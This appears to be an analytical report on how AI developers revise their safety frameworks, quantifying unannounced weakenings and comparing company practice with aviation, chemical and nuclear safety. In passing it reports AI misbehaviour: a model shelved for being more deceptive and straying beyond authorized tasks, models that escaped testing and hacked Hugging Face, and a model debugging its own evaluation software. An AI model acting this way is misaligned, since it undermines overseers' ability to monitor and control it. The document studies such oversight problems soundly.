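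Even a franker assessment helps only if it changes what the company does. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report on the results, but it does not plan to stop development. Suppose that under a strict rule, a company that has crossed a dangerous threshold admits it 30 percent of the time, and the resulting pause removes 90 percent of the risk. The rule then removes 27 percent of the risk on average. If under a softer rule the company admits it 90 percent of the time but takes measures that remove only 20 percent of the risk, that rule removes 18 percent on average. With these invented figures, the softer rule does better only if its measures remove more than 30 percent of the risk. The calculation leaves out the possibility that frank reports persuade governments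 to act, which is one of Karnofsky's hopes.

### A standard that stopped a release

OpenAI did let an internal standard stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

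OpenAI's staff reported that the model had failed the tests, even though failure had a firm consequence. This counts against the idea that an assessment can be honest only if little depends on it. But the consequence was far smaller than the one Karnofsky feared. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two, whereas Anthropic might have had to pause for years. OpenAI's models could also evidently meet the standard, which makes it a good example of the ambitious but achievable goals that Karnofsky recommends.

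One shelved model does not show how often OpenAI follows its standards, since outsiders may not hear about models the company released despite doubts. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, which suggests this was not the only delay. But shelving a release is also much easier than pausing development. OpenAI could keep training better models while GPT-6.1 Astra stayed off the market, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have required Anthropic to stop training.

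## How openly have AI developers changed their safety frameworks?

Most AI developers that revise a safety framework publish the new text with some account of what changed, but those accounts leave out many of the changes. In the most detailed comparison of old and new versions, developers clearly identified only about a third of the material changes. They were less likely to disclose that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Outsiders know much less about whether developers keep the commitments still in force.

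### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected all but three of the known public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, even one worded as weakly as "we may".

Zhu matched each commitment with its counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added it. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what must happen as a result. Rewording alone does not count, but replacing "will be updated" with "may be updated if deemed necessary" does, because it makes the update optional.

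Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change counted as "announced" if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partly announced" if the account named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. It was "silent" if nothing in the account pointed to the change.

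Anyone who has both versions of a framework can compare them and find a change that the developer's summary leaves out, but a reader who trusts the summary will miss it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*, and lenient rate = *S* / *M*.

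### OpenAI's first revision

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework with version 2 and published a changelog of twelve items. Zhu counted 42 material changes. OpenAI had announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and not announced 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore 57 percent (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24 percent (10 of 42).

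One change OpenAI announced lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported the change at the time and noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Experts were split over the revision as a whole.

The unannounced changes attracted less attention. Under a new footnote, versions distilled or fine-tuned from a model below OpenAI's "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but version 2 kept only a clause on outside evaluations, which OpenAI can use at its discretion. None of the twelve items in the changelog covered that change.

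OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. By Zhu's count, the update strengthened two existing commitments, added ten, and weakened, removed or moved 30. The two descriptions are compatible because the count weights every change equally, while one demanding new requirement could matter more or less than several lost details.

### The results across developers

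| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
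| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Calling a partly announced change silent is rather harsh, because a reader who learns that the safeguard requirements have changed at least knows where to look. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

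xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu did not calculate a rate for it. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

The table also omits five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of these and found only five material changes, all marked. If the other four had about as few, including them would lower the overall rates only slightly.

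Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it out of the binding part of the framework. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, but without them the figure is still 70 percent. If the 173 commitments that developers added are included, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. Developers can make a framework longer and more detailed while loosening its older commitments. Meta, for instance, added 57 commitments and weakened or removed 11.

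Under the strict reading, 70 percent of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least seven of the eight would go this way about 3.5 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a real pattern, though some of the individual comparisons are very weak. OpenAI's revision, for example, had only two strengthenings.

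California's disclosure law, which requires developers to publish a justification for material changes, did not obviously help. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five completed after, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. A developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed, and Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction.

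### Language models as coders

Deciding whether an account identifies a change takes judgment, and Zhu was the only person who made those judgments. A Claude model produced the first set of codes, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually.

To check the coding, Zhu had the same model repeat the whole exercise three times. The repeats matched one another closely but matched Zhu's judgments about what counted as announced less closely, so Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments. Fresh copies of the model then coded those 249 without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu made further corrections. These two steps moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced, which would have lowered the lenient rate by about 20 percentage points and left the strict rate unchanged.

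Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the commitment. Agreement was weaker on whether the developer had announced the change, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. They moved the strict rate for the sample by only a few points, from 58 percent under Zhu's codes to 52 and 55 percent under the two models' codes.

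All of these coders were versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots that comparing them would not reveal. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study. Zhu acknowledges the lack of independent human coders and has released the materials so that others can repeat the work.

### What the pattern implies about motive

Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit some changes. The first is specialization, which Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* and which can keep anyone in an organization from seeing everything it is doing. The people who write a changelog may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they omit weakenings more often. The second is decoupling, in which an organization displays one thing and does another, and it would explain both.

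Zhu does not conclude that anyone hid anything. The people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

Developers may also have announced weakenings less often because the weakenings were smaller changes on average, such as the loss of a detail. Anthropic's revision to version 3.0 gives this some support. The company explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause, the most important weakening in the document, but did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. To test this explanation, someone would have to rate the importance of each change and check whether developers still announced strengthenings more often than equally important weakenings.

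### Weakened commitments at xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and concluded that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification.

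xAI, for instance, weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also loosened its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new one mentions only "substantially accelerating" progress compared with the past. DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

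METR could check Anthropic's progress against the company's own threshold because Anthropic had set it at a doubling, but nobody could make the same check once "substantially" replaced that number.

A developer that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues take one company's commitment to a practice as evidence against claims that the practice is impractical. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can commit to something it does not know how to do, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it promised tests with a sixfold safety margin.

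### The study in the NPR report

WBUR's radio segment *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described companies that had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. It covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels.

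The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic explained its decision at length and OpenAI stated in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor. The index grades safety practices and does not measure how many changes the companies disclosed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades partly reflect those views, but anyone can check the retreat from pause pledges in the companies' own documents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, so the reviewers did not think its retreat had put it behind its competitors.

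According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each would do so only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

### Changing a commitment and breaking one

A developer that replaces a commitment's text before acting differently has changed the commitment, while one that acts against text still in force has broken it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic broke a commitment by missing a testing deadline by three days, and later changed the commitment to allow more time. The breach was minor, and the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

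Anthropic overlooked a gap in its misuse filters for eleven months. This case is harder to classify, because a developer that fails to provide a protection it intended may not have promised that every filter would work.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was plainly a safety failure, but it broke a commitment only if OpenAI had already promised to monitor such a model during testing. The company made the new monitoring mandatory only after the incident.

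Comparing texts, as Zhu did, cannot reveal a breach, because that requires knowing what the company did. Vague wording makes breaches even harder to identify. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. A developer that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise by continuing development. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues thought it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

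The small number of documented breaches is therefore weak evidence that developers keep their commitments. The chemical company's error reports similarly left out most of the times its operators departed from procedures.

### OpenAI's 2026 rewrite

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company paused some of its work on the model. On August 18, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had underscored the growing risks.

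OpenAI tightened its practices before the new framework was in place. It paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. The new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires about 20 percent more computing power, so a 100-day training run might take about 120 days on the same hardware. OpenAI evidently found these measures workable despite the burden.

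On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It used the threshold from its April 2025 framework rather than redefining it first. OpenAI also announced the framework's rewrite in advance and explained the reasons, which is more open than simply posting a new version. But readers still need to know which commitments the new text loosens, and a general explanation of why the old framework no longer fits would not show that.

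Readers also have to track more than one document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the new laws in California and the EU. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI dropped one of those practices, it might be unclear whether the duty to justify material changes applied.

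### Anthropic since version 3.0

Anthropic has become more open about changes to its main policy. By September 2026, it had published nine versions, with a redline for every revision after 3.0. The first redline, for version 3.1, was useful because a reader who relied only on Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed or only partly learned of two of the five material changes.

However, the large revision that produced version 3.0 had no redline. In that revision, Anthropic moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document and did not mention the move in its account of the changes. The compliance document has a detailed changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

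## Does frontline rule-breaking resemble a company loosening its own AI commitments?

Frontline rule-breaking differs in most respects from a company loosening its own AI commitments. A pilot who skips a checklist breaks a rule that someone else wrote and will be on board if anything goes wrong, whereas an AI company that loosens its safety framework changes its own promise and leaves much of the risk to other people. The company's testing staff are more like the pilot, because they follow procedures that others wrote, often against a deadline.

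### A pilot and a company

| | A pilot who skips a checklist | A company that loosens its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule | The airline, under a regulator's supervision | The company |
| Who departs from it | One crew, on one flight | Executives, for the whole company |
| Who gains | The crew saves time, and the airline may save money | The company and its investors |
| Who bears the harm | The crew, the passengers and people on the ground | Mostly people outside the company |
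| Can they change the rule? | No, they can only ask | Yes, usually without outside approval |
| How often feedback arrives | After every flight, though seldom about rare dangers | After each release, and perhaps not before a catastrophe |
| Who can see the departure | The other pilot, and occasionally an observer | Anyone can see the new text, but only insiders can see what the company does |

Frontline workers often know things about a job that the people who wrote its rules do not, so a step that most crews skip may well be faulty. A company that loosens its own AI commitment may also have learned something. But the company wrote the commitment and set the budget and schedule that made it hard to keep, so outsiders have less reason to conclude that the commitment itself was faulty.

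Who bears the harm affects how much risk people will accept. Suppose a shortcut is worth *G* to whoever takes it and has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, of which they would bear a share *s*. Taking it is in their interest if *G* is greater than *p* × *s* × *H*. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage therefore has reason to accept ten times the risk it would if it had to pay for all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, hard to trace or borne by others. It adds that a developer may lose market share to a less careful competitor if it delays a release for more testing.

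This difference is partly a matter of degree. AI executives would be among the victims of a worldwide catastrophe, though not necessarily of a biological attack in another country. Sharing a danger also does not make people careful if the danger seems remote. Airline crews deliberately broke a procedure on about half of the observed flights, although they would have been on board in any crash.

A pilot who considers a callout pointless can make it anyway, skip it or ask the airline to drop it. A company can rewrite its own rules, and Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the people affected have no way to contest its decisions. A company therefore has less reason than a pilot to break an unworkable rule in secret, but it has more opportunity to loosen a workable one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thought commitments could work without being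 ironclad because falling short would be embarrassing, but a company can avoid some of that embarrassment by lowering the standard first.

Frontline workers and AI companies both get little feedback about the risks they take, but the companies get less. A company that released 20 models without a catastrophe could rule out only risks above about 14 percent per release, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even that assumes the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, although it will probably be more capable.

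A new framework does not necessarily show that the company's practices have changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might tighten its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

### The people who run the tests

The situation of staff who test AI models is much closer to the pilot's. They have to finish evaluations on time, using prescribed methods, and write up the results. Most of them presumably did not write the framework and cannot delay a release on their own.

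In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several departures from it. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. They had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing how well a model works on its own with tasks that Anthropic believed gave a better measurement. Some tests left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. The chemical operators in Texas A&M's study had likewise substituted their own methods and left steps out.

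Anthropic judged that these departures posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to make its policy more flexible and track compliance better, which is roughly what a safety researcher might have advised a factory to do.

Testers can also face unworkable rules. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework guaranteed no time, resources or independence for evaluating risks. Much like the officers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, testers cannot comply if executives choose a release date that leaves too few days for the required tests, although the company could comply by delaying the release.

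In some cases, there is no rule to break. The forum post *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence its own evaluation. The post calls the episode part of a normalization of deviance, but also finds that no company or regulator had a formal protocol for such cases. The episode is therefore more like the pressure test at the Macondo well, for which nobody had written down what counted as a pass, than a broken rule.

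*Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on models that escaped their test environments, reports that OpenAI staff did not escalate early warning signs before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, and resumed the evaluations after a partial fix. OpenAI has acknowledged that its weak response to early warnings contributed to the incident. Similarly, BP's supervisors at Texas City went ahead with a startup after staff reported broken instruments.

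Some remedies from other industries may suit this work. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that gives employees more ways to report violations of its framework and lets them ask informally whether something would count as a violation. If they get quick answers, this option could work like the fast procedure changes at the American nuclear plants.

### Procedural and pause commitments

A procedural commitment is a promise to carry out a step, such as testing a model every six months or publishing a report, while a pause commitment is a promise to stop.

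| | Procedural commitment | Pause commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Mostly staff | Executives |
| Typical cost | Staff time and perhaps days of delay | Anything from a delayed release to years of lost progress |
| How it tends to fail | Staff do the work late, partly or carelessly | Executives change it, waive it or decide that it does not apply |
| Closest cases | Cockpit checklists, nuclear maintenance, the signed forms at Texas City | NASA's launch constraint and foam losses, BP's decision not to delay the startup |

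Airlines' go-around rule also specifies when to stop, but going around usually takes minutes, and the pilots did not write the rule. Their low compliance shows that people can ignore a rule even when stopping takes little time, but it does not show how executives would behave when stopping costs billions. NASA's managers are a closer match because they could waive the launch constraint themselves and had a schedule to protect.

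A careless test can also make a pause commitment ineffective without any executive breaking it. Suppose a company has promised to pause if a model can solve more than half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model solves each task 20 percent of the time on a single try. If the testers give it ten independent tries at each task and can recognize a correct answer, it will solve about 89 percent of the tasks. If they allow only one try, they will report a score of about 20 percent, well below the limit, so the company won't have to decide whether to pause.

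Most changes that developers make to their frameworks do not concern pausing. Of the 480 material changes Zhu recorded, only 60 altered what a developer must do in response to a test result, the category that includes pause commitments. Another 65 concerned test methods, and 86 concerned internal governance, such as who approves a decision. In revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers failed to clearly identify 53 percent of the changes to required responses, 72 percent of those to test methods and 78 percent of those to governance. Zhu did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

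### Do AI companies normalize deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They argue that these companies may drift toward disaster even if they complete every safety process and none of their employees are careless or malicious. They base this argument on four mechanisms from earlier research.

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
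- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** arises when the division of labor keeps safety information from the people who could act on it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs when regulators come to trust and rely on the companies they supervise.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate these mechanisms with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus, and modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The modified plane had software that could push the nose down. Boeing gradually gave it more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's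 behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. On both flights, faulty sensor data activated the software and the pilots could not override it.

Boeing is probably the best match for an AI company, because it judged the safety of its own product while racing a competitor. Three Mile Island is a different kind of case. Barkett and colleagues emphasize frontline drift there, with operators using informal workarounds to handle routine faults. This may help us understand AI testers, but it does little to explain why executives would drop a commitment.

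The evidence that these mechanisms operate in AI companies is uneven. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, but three appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any AI company had a safety framework. Their evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Those researchers had firsthand knowledge, but colleagues who stayed may have seen things differently.

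Barkett and colleagues also cite the Hugging Face hack as a warning against false assurance. The hack does show that companies can overestimate their control over a model, but OpenAI did not accept such escapes as normal. It responded by pausing some of its work and adding monitoring.

The erosion of oversight doesn't fit the AI case well, because the FAA had an independent role to lose, while AI companies have written and checked their own rules from the start. New laws have added some outside scrutiny, but the companies still do much of the checking themselves, which is the most important similarity to Boeing's self-certification.

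Barkett and colleagues concede they have no proof. They chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they lead to disaster. They also acknowledge that resignations and revised policies are equally consistent with "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

### A test for telling learning from normalization

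Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen capability thresholds. If companies are normalizing deviance, their revisions should follow competitive events, use more permissive wording, and further entrench clauses about competitors.

A researcher could run the test by coding the direction of each revision and using dates to check whether the revisions tended to follow safety findings or competitive events. Zhu coded the direction of twelve revisions but did not compare them with either kind of event, and nobody else appears to have done so.

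The direction of change fits normalization fairly well, since most changes to existing commitments loosened them. This was true of 78 percent of changes in revisions before 2026 and 72 percent in later ones, so the loosening has not obviously sped up. One exception is Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Direction alone cannot settle the question, because companies can also loosen a rule because they have learned something, as when Anthropic discovered that it could not measure the sixfold safety margin it had promised.

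Clauses about competitors have spread, as normalization would predict. OpenAI added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework newly allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. But such clauses do not always lower standards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

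The timing of revisions is harder to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The timing could mean that Anthropic had learned that stopping such insiders was unrealistic, or that it wanted to avoid a delay.

An event can also be both a safety finding and a competitive signal. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) argues that such a warning also advertises a technical advance and may prompt rivals to speed up. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Meta published a framework that changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not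 release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta could hardly have rewritten its framework in a day, so the timing was probably a coincidence, but someone who compared only the dates might count the change as a response.

Regulation can also cause revisions, but the test leaves it out. In February 2026, Microsoft changed its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. The change weakened the commitment, but the stated reason was neither new safety information nor competition.

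Competitive events are also so frequent that many revisions would come soon after one by chance. Suppose rivals release an important model every three weeks on average, at random times, and major safety findings arrive four times a year. If neither had any influence, about 76 percent of revisions would still come within 30 days after a rival's release, and only 28 percent within 30 days after a safety finding. The chance that all twelve of Zhu's revisions would fall within 30 days after a rival's release would be about 4 percent. A convincing test would need more revisions or a much narrower definition of a competitive event.

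Even a clear link to competition would not establish normalization. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization, which participants do not notice, with the "amoral calculator" who knowingly trades safety for gain. Executives of either kind might loosen a policy after a competitor's release, as might executives who had learned that their rivals would not slow down. Anthropic spent months debating whether to drop its pause commitment and explained the decision publicly, so the change does not look like unnoticed drift.

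A test based on documents would also miss changes in behavior. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had dropped its commitment to pause in February. On November 10, it had said that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the pause may well have been a response to safety information. A researcher who looked only at the framework's revisions would count the loosening in February but not the pause in November.

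Records of how people inside a company justified their decisions would be better evidence. Barkett and colleagues note that such records usually become available only after a disaster, as they did at NASA. Embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access is supposed to resemble an employee's, may soon provide another source. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had begun working with them. The evaluators could check whether staff defend shortcuts by pointing to earlier releases that went well, and finding this would be much more direct evidence of normalization than the date of a revision.
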